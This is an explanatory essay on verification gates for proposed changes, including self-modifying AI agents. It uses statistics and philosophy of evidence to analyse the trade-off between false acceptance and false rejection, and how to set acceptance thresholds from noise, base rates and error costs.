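# Strictness and acceptance in verification gates

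## What a verification gate decides and how it can err

A verification gate is a rule for deciding, from limited evidence, whether a proposed change replaces what a system now uses. For example, in drug approval, a regulator looks at trial results and either allows a new medicine onto the market or leaves doctors with existing treatments. In software release, a team tests a new build and either ships it or keeps the old one running. Some AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in many steps, often with tools) now include a verification gate for changes they propose to their own instructions or code.

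A verification gate can err by accepting a change that does nothing useful or causes harm, or by rejecting a change that would have helped. Most of what follows concerns the trade-off between these two errors.

### The parts of a gate

A proposer, which may be a person, a program or a model, submits a candidate to replace the incumbent, the version now in use. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programming agents that update themselves, gives the rule as a single equation, in which the next configuration is the candidate if the gate accepts it and the present configuration otherwise. The system therefore stays unchanged whether the candidate failed badly, just missed, or was one that nobody had time to test properly.

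A small experiment in *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) is simple enough to serve as an example throughout. It uses an agent that solves grade-school mathematics problems. The agent's language model stays fixed, and the experiment changes only its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every problem. Each round, a second language model suggests one edit to the prompt, such as adding or deleting an instruction. The gate then compares the edited prompt with the old one, always on the same 40 test questions. ZayxShawn held back another 120 questions, which the gate never used, to check afterwards which accepted edits had helped. Many self-improving agents use greedy acceptance at the gate, which means they take any candidate that scores higher than the current version.

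The quantity that matters here is the true gain, which is the candidate's accuracy over all questions of this kind minus the incumbent's. Nobody can observe it directly, so the gate has only the results on 40 questions. Its threshold is the amount of evidence from those results required to accept the candidate.

### The table of outcomes

The true gain can be positive, zero or negative, and the gate either accepts or does not. That makes six possible outcomes.

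| True state of the candidate | Gate accepts | Gate does not accept |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the incumbent | Improvement adopted | False rejection |
| Equal to the incumbent | False acceptance | Correct |
| Worse than the incumbent | False acceptance, and a harmful one | Correct |

A false acceptance is the acceptance of a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, so it covers both lower rows. A harmful acceptance is the serious kind of false acceptance, in which the candidate is worse than the incumbent. A false rejection is a failure to accept a better candidate. The right-hand column includes deferral as well as refusal, since the incumbent stays in place in both cases.

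A hypothetical example helps distinguish the three rates that go with the table. Suppose the proposer submits 100 edits. Of these, 20 would raise the agent's true accuracy by five points, 50 would leave it unchanged, and 30 would lower it. The gate accepts 15 of the good edits, 8 of the neutral ones and 2 of the bad ones.

The base rate is the share of all candidates that are improvements, here 20%. Power is the probability that the gate accepts a candidate that is better by a stated amount. The estimate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, for a gain of five points. It would surely be lower for a gain of one point, so the definition has to include the amount. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are improvements, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. The gate has made ten false acceptances, two of them harmful, and five false rejections.

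Unlike power, a gate's precision depends on the mix of candidates it receives. With a worse proposer, the same gate still has 75% power against a five-point gain, but its precision drops because it receives fewer good edits and more useless ones that it could accept by chance.

### Why "equal" needs its own row

Statisticians often combine the two lower rows and ask only whether the candidate is better. This works for counting false acceptances, but the count does not measure damage.

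Many edits to a prompt have no effect, and a gate that adopts one makes an error that doesn't lower accuracy. ZayxShawn's results include both harmless and harmful errors. In one set of runs, where the agent's answers were partly random and no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance adopted about 13 edits per run for the largest agent. The later check counted all of them as false, but the agent's accuracy ended where it began. For the smallest agent, greedy acceptance adopted about 21 edits per run, 82% of them false, and accuracy fell by roughly five points. Each agent had only three runs. The 120 questions are also too few to distinguish an edit that does nothing from one that does slight harm, so edits described as "equal" are often too close to tell apart.

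Simulation avoids that problem because the experimenter sets the true gains. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) compares two gates over thousands of simulated runs. Between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs contained at least one false acceptance with the more lenient gate, and 0.15% to 0.20% did with the stricter one. At least 98.7% of that reduction came from runs whose only false acceptances were candidates with no effect. Both gates very rarely accepted harmful candidates, so the stricter one had little harm to prevent. In another of the paper's tests, which used a gate that relied on a quick screening alone, every run with a false acceptance contained a harmful one. Two gates with the same false acceptance rate can therefore cause very different losses.

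The pointless swaps in the middle row still use computing time and give the people who run the system a new version to understand. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses a strict gate, which adopts a change only on a verified gain, never on a tie. That is a sensible default when the score measures everything anyone cares about. But a candidate that ties on accuracy and costs half as much to run is better, and a score that measures only accuracy misses the improvement.

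A candidate in the bottom row can fix the failure that prompted it and still be worse overall. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) describes a gate that replays earlier cases to see whether an agent's proposed change breaks anything. The gate rejected 383 candidates because of those replays, and 211 of them had improved on the original failure but degraded protected behavior. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The replays covered at most two protected cases in each round, so the count shows that such conflicts happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

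### Why the evidence is noisy

The table needs cells for errors because the gain measured on 40 questions can differ from the true gain. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two reasons for this. One is chance in which questions are drawn, since another 40, just as suitable, might happen to be easier. The other is that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing such scores, this second kind of noise can make a single model's results on two runs of the same test differ by more than the published scores of two rival models.

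The standard error puts a size on all this. It measures how far a score typically strays from the true accuracy. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. An agent that gets half of 40 questions right has a standard error of √(0.25/40), about 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. A rough 95% range runs some 15 points either side of the score. One question, meanwhile, is worth 2.5 points. So a candidate that beats the incumbent by a single question has shown a gain of less than a third of the uncertainty in either score.

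The difference between the two scores is even less certain than either score, because both contain random error. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score, or about 11 points. If both versions have an even chance of answering each question correctly and the edit has no effect, the edited version will still outscore the old one about 46% of the time.

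These figures still slightly overstate the precision of the evidence. They rest on the normal approximation, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found by simulation that this approximation tends to give error bars that are too narrow when there are only tens of questions. The problem is clearest at extreme scores. If an agent gets all 40 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty about its true accuracy. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements the paper recommends, would put that accuracy between about 91% and 100%.

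### Scoring both versions on the same questions

Paired scoring avoids some of the noise by comparing candidate and incumbent question by question on identical questions. In Wang's illustration, one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. The second may have had an easier exam, but that can't explain the gap if both took the same one. Pairing works because mostly the same questions are hard for both versions, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

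In the running case, a question is a win if the candidate gets it right and the incumbent gets it wrong, a loss if the reverse happens, and a tie if both get it right or both get it wrong. Ties carry no information about which version is better, and ZayxShawn's gate discards them. If the two versions are equally good, each remaining question is like a fair coin toss.

Suppose a candidate has five wins, three losses and 32 ties against the incumbent. It is ahead by two questions, or five points, but this is very weak evidence that it is better, because eight fair coins give five or more heads about 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of eight heads is 1 in 256. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses these two records to show why a gate should look at wins and losses separately. The reason is even clearer when the overall gain is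 the same. Twelve wins and four losses also put the candidate eight questions ahead, but equal versions would produce a record at least that good nearly 4% of the time, about ten times as often as eight wins and no losses. The average scores don't show this difference, or the four questions that the incumbent got right and the candidate gets wrong.

Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 11 points to about 7 when the versions disagree on eight questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models must typically differ by 11 points to pass the usual 5% test without pairing, and by 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

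Pairing reduces the number of questions needed, and it requires no extra runs where the gate has to run both versions anyway. Even with pairing, an experimenter in Miller's example needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of three points, with a 5% false-positive rate. With 40 questions, the same calculation gives around 15 points as the smallest gain with an 80% chance of detection. A gate on 40 questions that insists on good evidence will therefore miss most small improvements.

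### Two gates that need no evidence

A gate that rejects every proposal never makes a false acceptance and needs no test questions or statistics, but its power is zero because it also rejects every improvement. Wu and colleagues included such a gate in an experiment where the system had to choose settings for a numerical integration program and was scored on the share of tasks solved accurately enough. Rejecting every proposal left the score at its starting value of 47.22%, while their statistical gate reached 77.66%, also with no false acceptances in 2,000 runs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) limits risk and also requires the gate to keep accepting improvements, because otherwise a gate that rejects everything would count as a solution.

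The opposite gate accepts everything. It never makes a false rejection, so its power is 100% for a gain of any size, and its precision equals the base rate. With the 100 edits above, it would accept all twenty improvements, along with the fifty changes that do nothing and the thirty that do harm.

So we learn almost nothing about a gate from a low rate of one error until we know the rate of the other. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a gate sound if it never approves a non-improvement, and complete if it never blocks an improvement. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. The paper proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can be both if candidates may be any program. Better measurement helps with the errors that come from having only 40 questions, but the proof does not depend on noise, so in the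 fully general case some error would remain even with perfect records of every test.

### Where the two errors come from

Treating these as separate errors, each with its own rate, goes back to 1933. Hypothesis testing in the 19th century was sporadic, and people chose their test statistics by intuition, according to Lehmann (1992), in *Introduction to Neyman and Pearson (1933)*. Egon Pearson was uneasy about the logic of it and wrote to Jerzy Neyman, apparently towards the end of 1926, as Kendall, Bartlett and Page recount in an obituary of Neyman. Their 1933 paper, *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run, rather than a way to learn whether any single hypothesis is true. For a gate, the hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Rejecting that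 hypothesis when it is true is a false acceptance, and keeping it when it is false is a false rejection. Neyman and Pearson also allowed for remaining in doubt. They compared the choice to a court's, where convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty are both mistakes, and which is worse depends on the punishment and the danger to the public. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, they wrote, but where to strike the balance "must be left to the investigator".

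## How raising the threshold changes what gets through

The threshold is the main control over the balance between a gate's two errors, accepting useless candidates and rejecting good ones. Raising it rejects more candidates of both kinds, and how many of each depends on how much their scores overlap.

### One thousand candidates

Suppose a proposer submits 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are improvements. Each candidate's score is its measured gain over the incumbent divided by the standard error of that gain. With paired scoring, the standard error for the prompt edits tested on 40 questions was about seven points, so a score of 2 would mean a measured gain of about 14 points.

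For simplicity, this example assumes that every improvement has a true gain of exactly one standard error and that the other 800 candidates have no true gain. Chance then spreads each group's scores into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 1 for the improvements, N(1,1), and on 0 for the rest, N(0,1). The curves overlap heavily, with about 16% of the improvements scoring below 0 and about 16% of the useless candidates scoring above 1.

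| Threshold | Improvements accepted | Others accepted | All accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 | 400 | 568 | 30% |
| 1 | 100 | 127 | 227 | 44% |
| 2 | 32 | 18 | 50 | 64% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 81% |

Precision rises with each increase in the threshold, but the trade-off changes. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 keeps out 273 useless candidates and loses 68 improvements. Raising it from 2 to 3 keeps out only 17 more useless candidates and loses 27 improvements. Most of the candidates rejected in this step are good, because a candidate that scores exactly 2 has a 53% chance of being an improvement. Rejecting it can still be right if a false acceptance does more harm than a missed improvement, but precision alone doesn't show which is worse.

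### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, first developed for radar during the Second World War, shows every possible threshold on one graph. The vertical axis is power, and the horizontal axis is the false acceptance rate, the share of non-improvements that the gate accepts. In the example, a threshold of 1 gives 50% power at a false acceptance rate of 16%, and a threshold of 2 gives 16% power at 2.3%. The gate that rejects everything sits in the bottom left corner, and the gate that accepts everything sits in the top right. A gate that accepted candidates at random would lie on the diagonal between them.

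Changing the threshold moves the gate along this curve. Getting more power at the same false acceptance rate requires a better curve, which takes better evidence. Using 160 questions instead of 40 halves the standard error, so the same true gain of seven points equals two standard errors instead of one. A threshold of 2 still lets through about 18 of the 800 useless candidates, but it accepts 100 improvements instead of 32, raising precision from 64% to 85%. The gate could instead raise its threshold to 3 and still accept 32 improvements, with only one useless candidate.

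The Neyman-Pearson lemma, from Neyman and Pearson's 1933 paper, limits how much power any rule can get from the same 40 questions. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a given score is for an improvement than for a non-improvement. Among all rules with the same false acceptance rate, none has more power than the rule that accepts whenever this ratio is above a fixed cutoff.

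The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival rule that has the same false acceptance rate. Setting aside the scores that both rules accept leaves one set that only the likelihood-ratio rule accepts and another that only the rival accepts. The same share of all useless candidates falls in each set, because the two rules have equal false acceptance rates. But every score in the rival's set has a ratio below the cutoff, so that set contains fewer improvements for each useless candidate.

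In the example, the likelihood ratio at score s is e^(s − 1/2), which is about 1.6 at a score of 1 and 4.5 at a score of 2. The ratio always rises with the score, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the ratio, and no other rule based on the score does better. Neyman and Pearson also showed that, for bell curves of equal and known spread, the same cutoff is best whatever the size of the positive gain. The gate can therefore use the best rule even when the size of the improvements is unknown, although the rule's power depends on that size.

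### Precision and the base rate

The ROC curve leaves out the base rate, so it can't give a gate's precision. Out of all candidates, the share that are improvements and get accepted is the base rate times the power. The share that are useless and get accepted is one minus the base rate, times the false acceptance rate. Therefore:

precision = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × false acceptance rate)

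The same relation is easier to use with odds:

odds of improvement among accepted = odds among proposed × (power / false acceptance rate)

With 200 improvements and 800 other candidates, the odds that a proposed candidate is an improvement are 1 to 4. At a threshold of 2, power is about seven times the false acceptance rate, so the odds for an accepted candidate are about 7 to 4, which gives the 64% in the table.

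Suppose the proposer gets worse, and only 20 of the 1,000 candidates are improvements. The same gate then raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 1 to 7, a precision of about 12%. To get back to 64%, power would have to be about 85 times the false acceptance rate. On the original evidence, that takes a threshold of about 4.7, where the gate would accept roughly one improvement in 10,000. With four times the evidence, a threshold of 2.8 gives nearly the same precision and accepts 21% of the improvements. A lower base rate requires a stricter gate to maintain precision, but without more evidence, that gate can reject almost every improvement.

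Low power matters less when there are many candidates and only one has to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studies systems that make several attempts at a task and submit one at random from those that a verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system fails the task. With independent attempts, the chance of success is

precision × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

where a is the share of attempts the verifier accepts and N is the number of attempts. The part in brackets approaches 1 as attempts accumulate, so precision sets a ceiling that no number of attempts can raise.

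Under the formula, the best threshold in the 1,000-candidate example rises with N. With a single candidate, accepting it unchecked succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 17% at a threshold of 0 and 3% at a threshold of 2. Of the four thresholds in the table, the best is 1 with ten candidates (41% success), 2 with a hundred (63%), and 3 with a thousand (about 81%).

Iyengar found the same pattern on 492 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that AI agents try to fix. A language model acted as the verifier and estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct. When the agent had one attempt per issue, accepting only fixes that scored at least 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a correct fix that the verifier rejected had no replacement. Stricter thresholds helped when the agent had four or more attempts. Rejecting every candidate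 does less harm when a gate protects a working version than it did here, since the old version keeps running.

### When a stricter gate accepts worse candidates

Raising the threshold slightly rejects the candidates that scored just above the old one. Precision goes up if those candidates are less likely to be improvements than the ones that remain. A likelihood ratio that rises with the score guarantees this at every threshold. Without such a ratio, a stricter gate can have lower precision.

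For example, the scores of the 200 improvements could stay at N(1,1) while the other 800 scores, still centered on 0, have a standard deviation of 2. This might happen if the useless edits also made the agent's accuracy vary widely from one test to the next.

| Threshold | Improvements accepted | Others accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 247 | 29% |
| 2 | 32 | 127 | 20% |
| 3 | 5 | 53 | 8% |
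| 4 | 0.3 | 18 | 1.5% |

At a threshold of 4, nearly everything the gate accepts is useless, even though the gate looks very demanding. Useless candidates have more widely spread scores than improvements, so they produce most of the very high scores. The likelihood ratio of improvement to useless candidate peaks at a score of about 1.33 and falls on both sides. At a score of 4 it is about one sixth, which means that score is about six times as probable for a useless candidate as for an improvement.

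The lemma still holds here, but the best rule now accepts a band of scores instead of everything above a minimum. A gate that accepts scores between 0.33 and 2.33 lets through 131 improvements and 250 others, while a threshold of 1 lets through 100 and 247. Neyman and Pearson studied a case like this, where the two hypotheses could differ in spread as well as average, and found that the best region could have both a lower and an upper limit. Because the evidence is so poor, no rule based on these scores can push precision above about 37%.

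*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in training language models with imperfect reward scores. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper treats a candidate's score as its true value plus an error. Two of its theorems, which assume that the error is independent of the true value, describe what happens to the average true value of accepted candidates as the threshold rises without limit.

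The effect of raising the threshold depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If the error is light-tailed, in the strong sense that its tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper bound, the average true value of accepted candidates grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, with a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential and much more slowly than the tail of true value, the average eventually falls back to that of all candidates, which is no better than picking at random. This happens because an extreme score nearly always comes from a very large error on an ordinary candidate. The theorem for this case requires a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails alone.

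Rare faults can have an effect similar to that of heavy tails, which can't strictly occur on a test of 40 questions because no gain can exceed 100 points. In the first example, where both groups had the same spread, if one useless candidate in the 1,000 triggers a scoring bug and gets a score of 10, precision at a threshold of 2 falls only from 64% to 62%. At 3 it falls from 81% to 69%. At 4 it falls from 91% to 21%, because the gate is then expected to accept the faulty candidate and very little else.

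Light tails are also not enough if the error depends on true value. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average are scored with a normally distributed error of variance 4, and all others are scored exactly. The error averages zero at every level of true value, but the highest scores come more often from middling candidates with large errors than from exceptional ones. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the candidates that pass approaches zero, the average for all candidates.

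It is less clear how often real scores have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, models trained to predict how people would rate a response. Across tens of thousands of texts, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. That makes heavy-tailed errors less likely in these models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of true value. The problem gets harder when someone tunes candidates to the test.

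When a system submits the highest-scoring of many attempts, its success depends on precision at the very top of the score range, and so on the upper tails of the two distributions. In Iyengar's results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several weak verifiers gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answers were correct only about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

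A fixed threshold can also let through a larger share of wrong answers when the proposer changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a smaller and a larger version of the Llama 3.1 language model, using 19 reward models as verifiers. With 16 of the verifiers, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A gate tuned on an earlier proposer may therefore be more lenient with a new one than its operators think.

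### Moving the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005

Scientists have debated whether to make the threshold for statistical significance stricter. In many fields, a result counts as significant if its P value is below 0.05. The P value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed lowering the threshold to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Results between the two thresholds would be called "suggestive", and journals could still publish them.

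"Redefine Statistical Significance" argues for lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, partly because a P value of 0.05 is weak evidence. Under reasonable assumptions, such a result is only about 2.5 to 3.4 times as probable if the effect is real as if it isn't, while for a P value of 0.005 the ratio is about 14 to 26. The paper also uses the precision formula to calculate the share of significant findings that are false. Research on psychology experiments suggested that only about one tested effect might be real for every ten that are not. At those odds, more than 33% of significant findings are false under the 0.05 rule, however high the power. The 0.005 rule lowers that minimum to 5%.

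Replication projects also found that results with lower P values held up more often when other researchers repeated the study. In psychology, 50% of original findings with P values below 0.005 held up, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%, but from only 16 studies.

At the same sample size, a stricter threshold misses more real effects. Benjamin and colleagues argued that researchers can keep power at 80% by making samples about 70% larger. They accepted that this would mean fewer studies, but expected the savings from not following up false leads to outweigh the loss.

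If the total number of participants is fixed, a stricter threshold reduces the number of real findings as well as false ones, even when researchers enlarge their samples to restore power. Suppose that 100 of 1,100 hypothetical studies test real effects, with 80% power at the old threshold of 0.05. The old rule yields about 80 real findings and 50 false ones. If researchers adopt 0.005 and keep their samples the same size, power drops to about 50%, which leaves 50 real findings and 5 false ones. If they enlarge each sample enough to restore 80% power, they can run only about 650 studies with the same total number of participants, which yield about 47 real findings and 3 false ones.

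In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) rejected a single new threshold, which statisticians call "alpha". They shared the concern about unreliable findings but argued that nobody knows the base rate well enough to derive 0.005 from it, and that nobody has settled whether it should describe one researcher, one discipline or all of science. They also questioned the replication evidence. The difference in replication rates in psychology had a P value of 0.015, so it would count only as suggestive by the proposal's own standard, and some of it could be due to researchers adjusting their analyses until they crossed 0.05. Larger original studies might also leave less money for replications and discourage research on people who are hard to recruit, such as patients with rare conditions. Lakens and colleagues wanted researchers to choose a threshold for each study and justify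 it before collecting data.

That is a strong objection to a single threshold for all of science, but it is weaker against a stricter gate where the base rate is low. Benjamin and colleagues agreed that the threshold should vary by field. Genetics already used 5 × 10⁻⁸ for genome-wide searches, and particle physics used about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Lakens and colleagues answered that the genetics threshold only corrects for the huge number of tests and keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

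Other replies looked at what the threshold would do in practice. *Lowering the threshold of statistical significance to p < 0.005*, a response from political science, warned that journals might make the new standard a condition for publication, as they had with the old one, and that some researchers can't enlarge their samples because the historical record they study is fixed. A gate with a fixed set of test questions has the same problem. McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Abandon Statistical Significance*, would drop the threshold. A journal article can report the strength of its evidence and leave readers to judge, but a gate has to either replace the incumbent or keep it.

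Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *The world of research has gone berserk*, modeled how researchers would respond if journals enforced the stricter rule. In the model, researchers divide their resources among possible studies according to how many publications they expect from each kind. They choose each study's statistical power and how plausible its hypothesis is. Journals publish only positive results and prefer surprising ones. A "breakthrough" is a published true finding that had less than a 5% chance of being true before the study.

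Across nine versions of the model, moving the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005 raised the share of published findings that were true by 16% to 163% and cut the number of breakthroughs by 56% to 80%. The table gives the results for one version with moderate study costs and a moderate preference for novelty. It also includes a rule that makes low-powered studies harder to publish.

| Publication rule | Published findings that are true | Breakthroughs, relative to the 0.05 rule |
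|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| 0.05, with a power requirement | 79% | 80% |
| 0.005 | 97% | 34% |
| 0.005, with a power requirement | 98% | 30% |

The power requirement improves reliability less than the lower threshold does, but it preserves far more breakthroughs. Campbell and Gustafson also tried combining the 0.005 rule with a stronger preference for novelty. Reliability stayed high at 93%, and breakthroughs recovered to 72% of their original number, but journals published only about 2% of attempted studies, down from 5% under the old rule.

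These figures depend on the model's assumptions that scientists care only about publications and that there is a single effect size. Unlike the 1,000-candidate example, the model includes how proposers react to the gate. Under the stricter rule, researchers moved towards hypotheses that were more likely to be true from the start. Part of the gain in precision therefore came from a higher base rate, because researchers tested fewer ideas that would have been surprising if true.

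## Setting the threshold by the costs of the two errors

The right threshold depends on more than the number of good and bad acceptances, because a bad acceptance may do far more harm than a missed improvement, or far less. A gate that protects a hospital's dosing software should require more evidence than one that protects a spelling checker. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to calculate a threshold from the harm each error does.

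### The probability a candidate needs

Suppose a good change brings a gain G and a bad one brings a loss L. Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a particular candidate is good. Rejecting it keeps the incumbent and changes nothing. Accepting it brings an expected gain of pG and an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so accepting is better on average when pG is larger than (1 − p)L. That rearranges to:

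p > L / (G + L)

If the loss from accepting a bad candidate equals the gain from accepting a good one, a candidate needs a probability of being good above 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, it needs more than 90%. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, it needs just over 20%, so the gate should accept many candidates that are probably bad. This is reasonable because accepting a candidate doesn't require believing that it is good.

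The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G. People who can't name that ratio can often say at what probability they would act. A doctor who orders a biopsy once the chance of cancer reaches 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The people who run a gate can likewise calculate the ratio its threshold implies and ask whether they agree with it.

### The score a candidate needs

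In the example with 1,000 candidates, the odds that a candidate is an improvement are 1 to 4 before testing. A score of s multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, e^(s − 1/2). The gate should accept when the resulting odds are greater than L/G, which gives a threshold of

s = 1/2 + ln(4L/G)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the 4 comes from the odds against an improvement. The 800 other candidates have no effect on accuracy, so L has to represent some other cost, such as slower answers or a new security hole.

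| Loss from a bad change | Probability required | Score threshold | Improvements accepted | Others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the gain | 9% | −0.4 | 184 | 529 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 1.9 | 38 | 24 |
| Three times the gain | 75% | 3.0 | 5 | 1 |
| Nine times the gain | 90% | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

When a bad change does very little harm, the gate should accept even candidates that scored slightly worse than the incumbent. Their low scores may be due to chance, and in this example no candidate actually lowers accuracy.

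When the loss is nine times the gain, only about one candidate in 4,500 passes. The expected net benefit from a thousand candidates is then less than a twentieth of the value of one improvement, so testing them is hardly worthwhile. With four times as many test questions, the threshold at the same ratio of loss to gain drops to 2.8. The gate then accepts about 43 improvements and 2 other candidates, for a net benefit of about 24 improvements. Heavy losses therefore make better evidence much more valuable, and adjusting the threshold on poor evidence achieves almost nothing.

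### When a gate helps on average

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, give a condition for a whole gate instead of a single candidate. They study an agent that repairs programs and saves short written instructions for later use, with a gate that decides which instructions to keep. Such a gate improves the agent on average only if the accepted gains outweigh the accepted losses:

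base rate × power × G > (1 − base rate) × false acceptance rate × L

This is the same as requiring the gate's precision to be above L/(G + L). In the 1,000-candidate example, a threshold of 2 gives a precision of 64%, so the gate helps as long as the loss from a bad change is less than about 1.7 times the gain from a good one.

A gate can meet this condition and still have the wrong threshold. If L equals G, a threshold of 1.5 lets through 62 improvements and 53 others, which is a small net benefit. But the candidates that score between 1.5 and 1.9 include about 24 improvements and 30 others, so rejecting them would increase the net benefit. Average precision doesn't show this because the high-scoring candidates offset the weak ones near the threshold.

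### When most proposals do harm

Real changes don't come in just two kinds. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a threshold for changes whose true effects vary continuously, using language models that rewrite their own instructions. They assume that the true effects follow a bell curve and that the measurement errors follow another, independent one. The gate should then accept a candidate when

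measured gain > −μ × e² / s²

Here μ is the average true effect of all proposed changes, s is the standard deviation of those true effects, and e is the standard error of the measured gain. The formula comes from the best estimate of a candidate's true gain, which is a weighted average of its measured gain and the average for all proposals:

estimated true gain = (s² × measured gain + e² × μ) / (s² + e²)

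The threshold is the measured gain at which this estimate is zero. A noisy test has a large e, which pulls the estimate towards μ. If proposals differ widely, s is large and the measurement gets more weight.

When most proposals do harm, the average effect μ is negative and the best threshold is above zero. As with a low base rate, a high score is then more likely to be due to luck. Greedy acceptance, which uses a threshold of zero, is best only when the average proposal has no effect.

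On the 40-question test, e is about 7 points. If the average edit lowers accuracy by 3 points and s is 5 points, about 27% of edits are improvements and the threshold is 3 × 49/25, or about 6 points. With 160 questions, the threshold falls to about 1.5 points. If s is only 2 points, the threshold on 40 questions is about 37 points, which practically no candidate will reach. An ordinary 5% significance test requires about 11.5 points on 40 questions whatever the value of s, so it is too strict for the proposer with an s of 5 points and far too lenient for the one with an s of 2 points.

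The formula gives equal weight to a point of accuracy lost and a point gained, and it accounts for only one decision ahead. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a gate based on it did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

### Avoiding error and finding truth

Philosophers have long argued about a similar trade-off in deciding what to believe. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who talks himself into believing an old ship is safe. The ship sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because the evidence gave him no right to his belief. He concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

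William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that finding truth and avoiding error are separate aims. Anyone who cares only about avoiding error can succeed by believing nothing. James compared this to a general telling soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound. A gate that rejects everything has the same fault. James limited his argument to choices that evidence can't settle and that a person can't put off. He thought scientists could usually wait for more evidence, so he was not defending careless testing.

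Clifford's rule leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. Kenny Easwaran, in *Dr. Truthlove* (2016), and Kevin Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019), show how to derive an answer from the value of being right and wrong. Suppose a true belief has value R, a false belief has a cost W, and having no belief on the matter counts as zero. Believing a claim with probability p then has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W. This is positive when

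p > W / (R + W)

This is the gate's rule with R in place of G and W in place of L. Clifford's caution corresponds roughly to a very large W, and James's objection is that R matters too. If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, a person should believe only claims that are more than 90% likely to be true.

The two rules differ at low thresholds. If R were larger than W, the threshold for belief would be below 50%, and a person could have to believe both a claim and its opposite. Theories of belief therefore require W to be at least as large as R. A gate's threshold can be below 50%, because installing a candidate that is probably useless involves no contradiction. In addition, R and W measure only the value of being accurate, while G and L include everything that happens after the change goes live.

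### Who has to judge the costs

If the right threshold depends on how bad each error would be, anyone who sets one is making a value judgment. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this applies to science itself. Henschen's *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* sets out the argument in three premises: scientists accept and reject hypotheses, accepting a hypothesis means deciding that its probability is high enough, and that decision presupposes a value judgment. The conclusion is that scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

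Rudner's examples came from quality control. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient. We would need less confidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake there does little harm. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

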